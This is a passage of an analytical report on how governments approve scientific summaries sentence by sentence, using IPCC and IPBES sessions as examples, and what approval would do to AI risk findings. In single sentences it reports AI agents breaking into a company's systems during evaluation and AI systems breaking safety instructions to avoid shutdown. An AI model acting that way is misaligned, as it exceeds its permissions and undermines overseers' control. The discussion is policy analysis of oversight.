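# Government approval of scientific summaries and what it would do to AI risk findings

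## Expert panels, approved summaries and the two AI reports

Governments often ask panels of scientists to report what research has established about a subject. For reports on climate change and biodiversity, government delegates then approve a short summary sentence by sentence before publication. Governments do not approve the text of the two main international reports on artificial intelligence, although they helped to set up both. A United Nations panel of 40 experts writes one. An international team of more than 30 people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the other, the International AI Safety Report.

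No AI summary appears to have gone through government approval, so we can only infer which findings approval would change from what it has done to reports on the environment. Three groups of findings deserve the closest look because they affect the interests of powerful states and companies. All three appear in the July 2026 preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) (UN AI Panel). Its members wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the concentration of AI capabilities in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability. Loss of control here means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Concentration of power means that a few firms or states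 gather AI capability and the influence it brings.

### Assessments and their summaries

In a scientific assessment, experts gather the published research on a question, judge how good it is and how far the studies agree, and state what follows and how sure they are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known producer of such assessments, does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write its assessments, thousands of others review the drafts, and review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments (IPCC, 2024). The authors state their findings in calibrated language, which uses fixed terms such as "likely" or "high confidence" for stated levels of probability or confidence.

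The IPCC calls its assessments policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Authors may project how the climate would change under different scenarios and discuss what various responses would involve, but they do not tell governments which response to choose. The UN AI Panel works under almost the same rule, although governments do not approve its reports.

The full assessment is the underlying report. Governments approve the summary for policymakers, a much shorter document that condenses the assessment for ministers and officials. In February 2026, for example, the biodiversity panel finished an assessment of how businesses depend on and affect nature. Its summary has a short preface, ten key messages, 29 background messages, six figures and seven tables, according to the *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, part of a news service that covers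 UN environmental talks.

Governments approve the summary line by line, in a session where delegates agree on each sentence with the authors present. The chapters of the underlying report only need to be accepted as a whole. At the February meeting, delegates worked on the business summary on five successive days and then accepted the chapters without further comment. Decisions are made by consensus, so text passes only if no government maintains an objection.

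### The environmental bodies that use approval

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member countries, which meet in plenary at least once a year. According to the IPCC, they decide by consensus on its budget, its work programme and the outline of each report, and its working groups hold their own plenary sessions to approve summaries for policymakers. The seventh round of assessments began in July 2023.

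The figure of 195 still includes the United States, although the Trump administration announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the decision points out that the IPCC is not a treaty and has no formal exit. A government that wants to leave stops taking part. The United States had already done so in March 2025, when it missed a plenary for the first time since the IPCC was founded. Unless it returns, it will have no say over the wording of the reports now in preparation.

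The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate. Government delegates founded it in Panama City in April 2012, after seven years of consultations, and its first assessments appeared in 2016. IPBES had 153 member states in February 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and the chair noted at a meeting that month that the United States intended to leave.

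UNEP's Global Environment Outlook is a series of reports and has no membership of its own. The first edition came out in 1997 at the request of member states, according to UNEP's *Why the Global Environment Outlook matters*, and new editions follow about every five years. Each earlier edition came with a summary that governments had negotiated line by line and approved by consensus, according to an agency report on the news site TerraDaily. In *Global Environment Outlook 7*, Molotoks and Noble (2025) say that 287 scientists from 82 countries wrote the seventh edition. UNEP launched it on 9 December 2025 without an approved summary because governments had failed to agree on one.

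### The UN AI Panel

Governments set up the UN AI Panel much faster than IPBES. They called for it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and created it eleven months later through General Assembly resolution 79/325. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot join. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when they apply and throughout their term.

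The Panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must give the UN one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and can choose to add thematic briefs. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI. This matters for any later comparison because it removes some of the most sensitive material before drafting begins.

The resolution contains no step at which governments approve, vote on or amend the experts' text. Governments encounter the Panel's work at two points. Its co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear member states' views, and the Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts up to two days. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the UN adds that the findings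 are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat, which UN officials run, does not direct the scientific work.

There is some dispute among governments about why the UN AI Panel's reports do not need government approval. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, gives an account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that the developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, while countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on a fuller set of principles and settled for a resolution that Oweke calls vague. The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of member states that decides how to prepare and approve reports. The resolution gives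 the UN AI Panel no such body and does not specify who should write its rules of procedure. On this account, the absence of approval seems partly deliberate and partly a result of the negotiators' failure to agree.

It may also be temporary, because the resolution allows the General Assembly to reconsider the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. That review will take place in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Governments that want a say over the Panel's wording could presumably ask for it then.

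More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. The Secretary-General recommended 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote. The tally comes from the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, which also records that the United States requested the vote and called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Panel nevertheless includes two Americans, as well as two Chinese members. Under the consensus rule of the IPCC and IPBES, a single sustained objection could have blocked the list.

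The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026, elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and published the preliminary report on 1 July. They had worked on it for three months, in one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. In the report's disclaimer, the panel takes responsibility for the content and states that it "exercised full discretion" over what went in. The report represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point, and does not represent the views of the UN or of any government. This consensus is looser than the consensus required in an approval session, since it means general agreement among 40 experts and no single member could veto a line.

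The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* opens with an executive summary of about three pages, the closest thing the Panel has to a summary for policymakers. Many officials will probably read only this part. The report's web page provides the summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. If governments ever gained the right to approve the Panel's work, they would most likely use it on the summary.

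The Panel is free from government editing, but it can still be influenced in other ways. Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. But the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private fund helped to pay for the work, and by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology companies. Oweke doubts that the Panel can fully shield itself from the industry it assesses. Government approval would not obviously help with that problem, and it could let the same companies influence the findings through the states that host them.

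The Panel has since used its power to issue briefs. During the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the Panel published an assessment of the incident and its implications for human control of AI (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). It released the brief in an advance unedited version so that world leaders would have it at their annual gathering in New York. By comparison, an assessment cycle takes six to seven years at the IPCC and three at IPBES, according to Oweke. Much of that time goes into reviewing drafts, so approval accounts for only part of the difference. Oweke also notes that the Panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

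### The International AI Safety Report

The second AI assessment is older than the UN AI Panel and is not a UN project. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio chairs this effort too, and two members of the UN AI Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two reports is not wholly independent confirmation of their findings.

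Governments have a formal but purely advisory role in this project. The *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published by the UK government, describes the procedures for the first edition. Each nation at the Bletchley summit and the UN could name a representative to an Expert Advisory Panel, which was to meet at least twice and comment on drafts. The chair had to seek consensus among the panel's members, but decided if they could not agree. The chair also made the final decisions on the report's scope, who wrote it and its exact wording.

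Panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could ask for a footnote or an appendix noting their view. This resembles a dissent footnote, which records in an approved document that a named government disagrees with a passage. In both cases, objectors can have their disagreement noted but cannot remove the passage.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement for the 2026 edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the advisory panel, which gave "technical feedback only". The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Civil society groups and companies also reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers considered all these comments and adopted them "where appropriate", keeping full discretion over the content.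 A government could therefore object to a sentence through its nominee, and a company through its reviewers, but neither could require a change.

The 2026 edition is narrower than the UN AI Panel's report. It mainly covers risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves broader concerns, such as human rights and fairness, largely to other assessments, including the Panel's. The UK's AI Security Institute provides much of the secretariat and the British state holds the copyright, but a disclaimer says the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

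### Fidelity and legitimacy

The case for or against government approval depends largely on two qualities. The first is fidelity, which is how closely a summary matches the content, strength and emphasis of the experts' own findings. A summary loses fidelity when it omits a finding, changes "will" to "may", or puts a central warning in a subordinate clause near the end. Because fidelity is measured against the underlying report, a summary can faithfully reproduce the report's mistakes. Summaries written without governments can also lack fidelity, since experts can misjudge the balance of their own chapters when they condense them.

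A report is legitimate when governments and others accept it as a fair and authoritative basis for decisions. Oweke argues that governments grant political legitimacy to institutions that respond to their priorities and reflect their national circumstances, whereas scientific credibility depends on rigour and the freedom to present evidence that governments find uncomfortable. He thinks too much government involvement can damage that credibility, while complete isolation can make the findings irrelevant to policymakers.

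When the General Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel, the representative of Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and other states, called the Panel's scientific excellence and independence essential to its legitimacy. If governments had a right to edit the Panel's summary, those states might consider the summary less legitimate, even if every government had agreed to it.

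## How governments approve a summary sentence by sentence

In March 2023 the IPCC met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of its latest Synthesis Report, which draws together its sixth round of assessments. One sentence in the draft said that emissions from existing and planned fossil fuel infrastructure, such as coal plants and gas pipelines, would exceed the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C of warming. That budget is the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes 1.5°C. The draft also referred to the larger budget for 2°C. By the end of the week, governments had added a condition to the sentence and removed the reference to 2°C, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023).

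### Before the session

By then the sentence had gone through several drafts. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a team led by the IPCC chair writes a Synthesis Report in two parts, a summary of 5 to 10 pages and a longer report of 30 to 50. Experts and governments comment on both, the team revises them, and governments receive the revised drafts eight weeks before the session. In 2023 the team took much of the summary, often word for word, from reports the IPCC had already finished. Delegates could therefore defend a phrase by pointing out that governments had approved it before.

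The IPCC's main assessments come from three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways of limiting it. The co-chairs of each group are responsible for drafting its summary. Once the full report is complete, governments receive the government review draft and send written comments. The summary's authors then revise the draft again, and delegates work from this revision in the approval session (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016, *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*). In the one summary that Mach and colleagues followed through every stage, the summary's authors made most of the changes before the session opened.

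Authors also learn from the written comments which words governments will dispute. Hughes's *The Politics of Approval* reproduces comments on the 2014 summary about limiting emissions. China complained that the draft highlighted recent global emissions "in a selective manner" and asked for historical and per-person figures. Another comment called a statement about developed countries' responsibility for past emissions "biased and factually incorrect". Both sides were negotiating a new climate agreement at the time and expected the summary to affect it.

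Authors have roughly two weeks to redraft after the last comments arrive, and they do much of this work at the venue in the final days. Governments often see the new version only a day or even an hour before the session starts. Hughes says the organisers choose this timing deliberately. If governments get the text early, they have time to develop strong positions, but if they get it very late, they may open the session with complaints.

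### In the session

Staff project the passage under discussion on a screen, and its authors sit on the podium beside the chair. The authors explain what they have changed and where the evidence is in the full report. Delegates then ask questions and propose wording, and the authors say whether each proposal fits the report's chapters.

When the infrastructure sentence came up, Saudi Arabia proposed that it refer to emissions from existing infrastructure "without additional abatement", meaning without further measures to cut a plant's emissions, such as capturing its carbon dioxide. The plenary accepted the change and set the passage aside. On Sunday morning, delegates saw a revised version that included the Saudi condition and no longer mentioned 2°C. Luxembourg and Germany asked why the reference was gone, and China opposed its removal. Germany also thought the words about abatement seemed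 to prescribe policy. The authors replied that a comparison with 2°C would need a further statement and that the text was balanced. The United States and India, with Saudi support, urged the meeting to move on, and delegates approved the passage.

The approved sentence is accurate, and the narrower reference to existing infrastructure had some basis in the earlier reports. When governments discussed a later paragraph, Denmark pointed out that the working group on limiting emissions had referred only to existing infrastructure. That paragraph also compared emissions with the 2°C budget, so the comparison may have stayed in the summary even though it was removed from the headline. But the headline lost some of its force. A reader could now take it as an argument for fitting carbon capture as easily as for closing plants. This suited Saudi Arabia's earlier position. Hughes counts seven attempts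 by Saudi Arabia, at the 2022 session on limiting emissions, to add the word "unabated" to sentences about emission cuts.

When delegates cannot settle a passage in plenary, the chair sends it to a small group, either a contact group or a huddle. A contact group has scheduled meetings and usually two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. A huddle is less formal and may take place in a corridor, led by a member of the IPCC's elected bureau. Delegates can use it to question the authors closely about what a term implies for their negotiating position. Some send a photograph of the proposed wording to their capital or phone a minister for instructions. The group takes its text back to the plenary, which can still reject it.

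One huddle in 2023 dealt with a sentence on greenhouse gases that named carbon dioxide and methane in brackets. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete the brackets, while the United States preferred to keep the sentence unchanged. New Zealand suggested wording that would rank carbon dioxide ahead of methane, and Saudi Arabia and China objected. The huddle removed the brackets and put the exact contribution of each gas in a new footnote.

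### Approve, adopt and accept

In IPCC terms, delegates "approve" a text only when they have discussed and agreed it line by line. They "adopt" a text when they endorse it section by section, as they do with the longer part of a Synthesis Report. They "accept" a text when they have not discussed it line by line but consider it a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject. The chapters of an ordinary assessment need only acceptance, and the cover must state that governments accepted the report but did not approve it in detail.

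After a working group approves its summary, the full IPCC must still accept it but cannot change it, because all governments could already take part in the working group's session. Once the chapters are accepted, authors may make only minor edits and the changes needed to make the chapters consistent with the summary. They must list the consistency changes in writing.

The summary is meant to follow the chapters, but at the end of the process the authors adjust the chapters to fit the summary. This makes it harder to measure how faithful the summary is, because a researcher who compared only the published versions might miss a change that the authors had carried back into the full report. The IPCC later publishes the earlier drafts with the comments and the authors' replies, so researchers can check for such changes.

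IPBES uses the same three terms and requires consensus for all of them. Under its procedures, experts check a translation of the draft summary into the six official UN languages before governments receive it. Governments should ideally send written comments at least two weeks before the session. These comments do not lead to a new draft. According to the IPBES guide to assessments, they only help the authors prepare. Delegates therefore begin with the text they have already criticised, and corrections that IPCC authors would make beforehand presumably have to wait for the session. A contact group does most of the line-by-line work, then presents the summary to the plenary for approval.

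### The governments' veto

Any government can hold up a sentence or keep out new material by refusing to join the consensus. In 2023 France asked for the summary to include a figure from the longer report that showed how emissions lead to warming. Fifteen other governments supported the request, but Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it. Delegates failed to agree in a small side meeting, and the figure stayed out.

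This veto is not absolute at the IPCC. Under Principle 10 of its governing principles (IPCC, 2013), the panel must use its best endeavours to reach consensus on a report. If delegates judge that consensus is impossible, those who disagree explain their views and can ask to have them recorded. Disagreements about science go in the document concerned, where appropriate, and disagreements about policy or procedure go in the report of the session. In principle, a sentence could stay in a summary despite an objection if a footnote recorded the objection.

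A country may drop an objection to avoid such a footnote. At a session in Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia objected to text that a small group had agreed in its absence. Hughes recounts that Saudi Arabia withdrew the objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. A reservation in the session report is much less visible, because it does not appear in the summary. After the 2014 session on limiting emissions, the IPCC attached reservations by Saudi Arabia and Bolivia to the report of the meeting, and Venezuela later had its own added, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *40th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-40)* (2014).

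The IPCC has a separate rule for disagreements among scientists. According to a presentation of the current procedures by the IPCC's chair (Skea, 2025), lead authors must record views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus if those views are scientifically or technically valid. This protects a minority position in the literature whether or not any government supports it, but does not guarantee that the position will appear in the summary.

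A government also has to be present to use its veto. The 2023 session ran two days late, and by Saturday night many delegates who could not change their travel plans had left, including many from developing countries. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the Synthesis Report sessions Hughes examined, 104 typically sent a single delegate, who could not follow a huddle and the plenary at once. In practice, therefore, consensus means that no government still in the room maintains an objection. Most objections come from a few governments. At the working group sessions of 2021 and 2022, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions.

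### The authors' veto

The authors can refuse wording because the summary must be consistent with the full report, but under the rules this power is rather weak. At the IPCC, the scientists in charge of the chapters "should be consulted" about consistency. At IPBES, the chapter scientists and the report's co-chairs should attend the session to make sure that governments' changes fit the findings. Neither body gives the authors a formal vote.

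In practice the authors have more power than this suggests, because delegates and chairs usually treat them as the judges of what the evidence supports. In 2023 Iran wanted to mention natural causes of warming, and an author objected that their contribution was minimal. India asked for a footnote giving the lifetime of each greenhouse gas, but an author refused because scientists do not agree on a single lifetime for carbon dioxide. When Ecuador questioned the words "high confidence" in another sentence, the chair, Hoesung Lee, reminded delegates that the authors were responsible for such qualifiers.

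The authors do not always win, even on calibrated language. At a 2007 session on the impacts of climate change, a lead author reportedly walked out after objections from China and Saudi Arabia led to a lower level of certainty in one statement, though Hughes notes that accounts of the incident differ. Authors can refuse a change most easily when the full report is precise on the point, because they can show delegates what the new wording would contradict. If a full report on AI described a risk in general terms, its authors would probably have less to point to when a government asked for weaker language in the summary.

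A more basic limit of the authors' veto is that it can keep a false sentence out of the summary but cannot stop governments from removing a true one. In April 2014 governments removed much of a section on international cooperation from the summary about limiting emissions. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped draft it, complained to the co-chairs of the working group. The co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014) that governments had been unlikely to approve all the findings. They also pointed out that the authors had agreed to the remaining text, and that the deletions had not affected the chapters or the technical summary, a longer digest for specialists. Stavins published the deleted section on his blog. Hughes regards such protests as largely symbolic, because the governments had already excluded the findings from the text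 they endorsed.

The IPCC (2010) has nevertheless listed word-by-word approval as one of the four main reasons its reports are faithful to the science. It argues that the procedure gives one person or a small group little opportunity to shape the message. This seems reasonable when the risk is that an author overstates a finding, since delegates with opposing interests will all examine the sentence. It is much less convincing when the risk is omission, because a few determined governments can get a finding left out.

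### What can happen to a sentence

Delegates and authors have five main ways of dealing with an objection, besides leaving the sentence as it is. The examples come from the March 2023 session unless stated otherwise.

- They can soften the claim by choosing a weaker word or a lower level of confidence. In one paragraph, "strong" emission reductions replaced "deep, rapid, and sustained" ones.
- They can qualify it by stating a condition or limiting where it applies. "Without additional abatement" is a qualification, as is a footnote that restricted a finding on mental health to the regions the authors had assessed.
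- They can add context that changes how readers understand the claim. The draft gave carbon dioxide emissions for 1990 to 2019. At India's request, supported by five other governments, the summary also gives the figure for 1850 to 1989, which was 58% of the historical total.
- They can move material to a footnote or leave it to the full report, as they did with the contributions of individual gases.
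- They can delete it. On 1 November 2014 the IPCC deleted a whole box on the aim of the UN climate convention and replaced it with one sentence noting that the report contained relevant information.

Governments also use this process to strengthen text. Switzerland persuaded the 2023 meeting to replace "strong" with "deep, rapid, and sustained" in a headline, the reverse of the change made elsewhere. Other revisions only clarify or correct a sentence.

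The authors can check a softened claim for consistency with the evidence in the chapters, but added context is harder to resist because it is usually true. In response to India's request, the authors confirmed that both emission figures were scientifically accurate and warned only that the text would become longer. The earlier figure draws attention to countries that industrialised first, and the later one to recent growth. New Zealand, the United States and Australia had wanted to stress the later period. Neither figure could make the sentence false, but the choice between them affected its emphasis, which is part of fidelity.

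### A numerical illustration

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two vetoes interact. Suppose a sentence's strength ranges from 0, which conveys nothing, to 10, the strongest possible claim. The authors will accept nothing below 5 because weaker wording would contradict the full report. Three governments will accept at most 9, 8 and 6.

The draft sentence has a strength of 8, which two of the governments accept but the third does not. Only a wording with a strength from 5 to 6 can pass. The authors want to stay as close to their draft as possible, so the approved sentence has a strength of 6.

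Now suppose the third government will tolerate only 3. The authors need at least 5, so no wording satisfies everyone and the sentence is deleted.

More generally, let *d* be the strength of the draft, *a* the authors' minimum and *g* the lowest of the governments' maximums. The draft always meets the authors' minimum. If *g* is at least as large as *a*, the final strength is the smaller of *d* and *g*. If *g* is smaller than *a*, the sentence is dropped.

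Only the most reluctant government affects the result. If the other two governments would tolerate 10, the sentence would still come out at 6, whereas under a majority vote it could have stayed at 8. As the reluctant government's limit falls from 8 to 5, the sentence gradually weakens, but once the limit drops below 5, the sentence disappears. Authors also can't get a stronger sentence simply by raising their minimum. If they raised it from 5 to 7 while the third government's limit stayed at 6, they would lose the sentence.

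Real sessions are less mechanical than the model, partly because governments make bargains across paragraphs. In 2023 India agreed to a sentence about low emissions per person in the poorest countries and small island states on condition that the next sentence addressed unequal consumption. The model treats each sentence separately, so it would miss this exchange. It also leaves out added text, although summaries generally grow longer during approval, and a new sentence can make the claim beside it seem less important without changing that claim's wording. The model gives governments only an upper limit on how strong a sentence can be, but some governments want stronger wording and may object if a sentence becomes too weak.

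Much also depends on the chair. Experienced chairs told Hughes that they go slowly at first and listen to delegates' concerns to earn trust, which they draw on when time is short. A chair can also take the most disputed passages early, because delegates who run out of time may delete text that they could have settled with another day. On the last afternoon of the 2014 session on the Synthesis Report, the chair, Rajendra Pachauri, proposed deleting the box on the climate convention, citing disagreement and lack of time. Norway, Germany, Venezuela, China and Chile wanted to try again, but the meeting agreed to the deletion.

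The model also assumes that a government will hold to its limit whatever other governments think. But being the only one to block a sentence can be embarrassing, and a government that does it often may lose the goodwill it needs for other passages. In 2023 India asked to delete a sentence stating that carbon dioxide concentrations were higher than at any time in at least two million years. It argued that the sentence gave policymakers nothing to act on. Nineteen governments objected, many saying that the comparison conveyed how serious the situation was, and the meeting approved the sentence unchanged.

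## What is left out before governments see a draft

Delegates in an approval session mostly argue about sentences in the draft, and some findings never make it into the draft. A panel's mandate can rule out a subject. At the IPCC, governments also approve the outline of each report before its authors start work. Authors who expect objections to a finding may weaken it or leave it out before any government reads the draft.

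### The mandate

The clearest limit on the UN AI Panel is in the preamble of resolution 79/325, where the UN General Assembly notes that the Panel's activities are "limited to the non-military domain". The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which drew together governments' early views in February 2025, did not include this limit. The first full draft of the resolution, dated 19 March, did not include it either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), which represents technology companies, reprinted that draft with its suggested edits.

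The limit then grew over three revisions. On 4 June, the second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that had called for the Panel. The third revision, on 24 June, applied the words to the resolution itself. The fourth, on 17 July, extended them to the activities of the Panel and the Global Dialogue (UN General Assembly, 2025), and governments adopted this version in August. The July change probably matters most, because if the words had applied only to the resolution, the Panel could have argued that it could still cite military evidence relevant to a civilian risk.

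Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights and technology policy, objected a week before the third revision. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), it read the reference to the Compact as already limiting the Panel's scope and warned that this could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses, even where they clearly affect human rights. Negotiators then made the limit more explicit. No government seems to have contested it in public. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United Nations' account of the meeting that adopted the resolution, shows speakers discussing development, inclusion and scientific independence but not the military exclusion. The drafts do not record which governments asked for the exclusion.

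One reason for the limit may be that governments discuss military AI elsewhere. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, in turn, excludes civilian AI. Separate talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on describing the weapons as "lethal" because the group's mandate uses that word. Most states wanted to drop it, and some feared that keeping it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects. Bruun and colleagues trace such apparently technical disputes to states' interests in how broad the talks should be.

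Some of the most serious AI risks span civilian and military uses, since a company can sell the same model to a hospital and an army. The Panel can report laboratory evidence that AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and it can warn about amateurs using AI for cyberattacks. But it would have difficulty covering an army's loss of control over an autonomous weapon, or a government's use of military AI to stay in power. An official who reads only the Panel's reports might wrongly conclude that the experts had found little to worry about in military AI.

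The Panel's task narrowed in other ways during the negotiations. Under the February paper, the Panel would have assessed AI capabilities, looked ahead to future developments, given early warnings and started some research of its own. The adopted resolution mentions none of these tasks and limits the Panel to existing research. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) had asked for a clear statement that the Panel would do no new research, and CCIA had suggested similar wording. Negotiators may have agreed for their own reasons, since the IPCC does no research either.

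Restricting an assessment to existing research is awkward when the subject changes as quickly as AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that evidence lags behind AI development and may arrive too late for the decisions that need it. The IPCC started with more freedom. Its founders asked it to "formulate response strategies", which is closer to giving advice than its present rules allow. They did not specify what kind of assessment it should perform (Târziu, Gusheva and colleagues, 2024, *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?*). Its leaders wrote their own rules over the first few years. Bert Bolin, its first chairman, later recalled that this gave them great flexibility.

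So far the narrower task has not held the UN AI Panel back much. The first finding in its preliminary report is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people can measure or govern them. Its September brief covered an incident from the same summer, and in its FAQ on the Panel, the UN still calls it an early-warning system. The Panel has been able to interpret its mandate broadly because no government can strike out its text. In an approval session, a delegate who disliked a sentence about future capabilities could point out that governments had removed the word "capabilities" from the mandate. A narrow mandate would therefore probably exclude more if governments also approved the summary.

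### The outline

The IPCC's member governments can also shape a report before anyone writes it. Lahn (2020) explains in *Changing climate change* that experts nominated by governments first outline every chapter, and governments then approve the outline. A subject missing from the outline has no chapter and no team of authors to assess it. Authors can still raise it under another heading, but there will be less material on it for the summary.

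Governments can use this stage to add subjects as well as remove them. When the IPCC planned its fifth assessment in 2009, several governments asked what it would take to keep warming below particular thresholds, usually 2°C, and the authors took the request seriously. The EU was promoting the 2°C limit in the negotiations for the Copenhagen climate summit.

Governments approved the outlines of the three main reports for the current seventh cycle at a plenary in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025, which the United States did not attend. They could not agree on the outline of a smaller report on how countries should count carbon dioxide removal in their emission inventories. One point of dispute was whether it should cover methods that remove the gas from the sea.

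Governments can object to a chapter heading more easily than to a finding. In an approval session, the authors can point to the evidence behind a sentence, but at the outline stage nobody has yet assessed the evidence for the chapter. If governments had to approve the outline of an AI assessment, a reluctant state could argue that loss of control was too speculative for its own chapter, or that another UN body already dealt with the concentration of power. If approval required consensus, other governments might accept a vaguer heading to get the work started. A vague heading does less damage than a missing one because the authors can still decide what to put under it.

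The UN AI Panel chose the structure of its own report. Some of its headings are findings, such as "Only a handful of actors have trained frontier artificial intelligence models". Governments could hardly have approved that heading in advance, because an outline normally names a topic without stating the conclusion. Governments can still tell the Panel what they want it to cover. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, China urged them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations. Britain asked them to agree on rules for writing reports and handling differences of opinion, and to publish those rules. The Panel is free to decline such requests.

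### The authors' own caution

Even when the mandate and outline are broad, scientists may prefer the less alarming of two defensible statements. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call this "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed comparisons of past climate predictions with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated some important changes, particularly in the IPCC's reports on physical science. Overestimates were less common. They concluded that climate scientists, though often accused of alarmism, lean towards caution.

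Their explanation emphasises the culture of science more than pressure from governments. Scientists value restraint, scepticism and detachment, and a dramatic claim can make its author look less objective even when the evidence supports it. Authors may therefore demand stronger proof for an alarming result than for a reassuring one.

Their cases include predictions of ozone loss over the Arctic and of the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. The IPCC's 2007 projections of sea level rise ranged from 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range did not include the full effects of ice sheets flowing faster into the sea, because the authors found too little published research to estimate them. They said so in the summary, but anyone who remembered only the numbers would have missed that the rise could be much larger.

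This case also suggests an objection to the argument, which is that a projection can be too low because scientists do not yet understand a process, whether or not they avoid dramatic claims. Other predictions have held up well. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections of global temperature and found that 14 matched what had happened, after allowing for differences between the expected and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. The IPCC has also overstated risks. Its 2007 report on impacts wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. A tendency towards caution seems plausible for some findings, especially those about large risks that scientists understand poorly, but the evidence does not show that it applies to all findings.

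If Brysse and colleagues are right about the cause, experts would hold back somewhat even without an approval session. The UN AI Panel's reports may already be cautious for this reason. Approval would give authors another reason to be cautious, and it would be hard to tell how much each reason contributed.

### The carbon budget in 2013

Expecting resistance can also make authors more thorough. Lahn studied how the carbon budget, which was absent from the IPCC's 2007 report, became central to the next one. He used drafts, review comments and interviews with scientists who took part.

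The idea depends on two physical effects that happen to roughly cancel out. Each additional tonne of carbon dioxide traps a little less heat than the one before, but the oceans also absorb a smaller share of emissions as the world warms. Every tonne therefore adds about the same amount of warming whenever people emit it. If *k* is the warming per tonne, a temperature limit *T* allows total emissions of about *T*/*k* over all of history, before allowing for other greenhouse gases. Subtracting what people have already emitted gives the remaining budget.

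The political consequences were obvious. Emissions would have to fall to almost zero, much of the world's coal, oil and gas would have to stay in the ground, and governments would have to argue over who could use the rest of the carbon budget.

No government had asked for the concept when the IPCC planned the report. The scientists who wrote the chapter on long-term climate change introduced it because they wanted to offer policymakers something new. Some of them had helped develop it in studies published in 2008 and 2009. When scientists presented two of the 2009 papers to climate negotiators, the negotiators replied that the findings would first have to go through the IPCC.

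The authors gathered from review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the idea, so they backed each sentence of the chapter with many references to published research. During the approval session in September 2013, they also kept in touch with colleagues elsewhere who could compile new figures whenever a delegate asked for more information.

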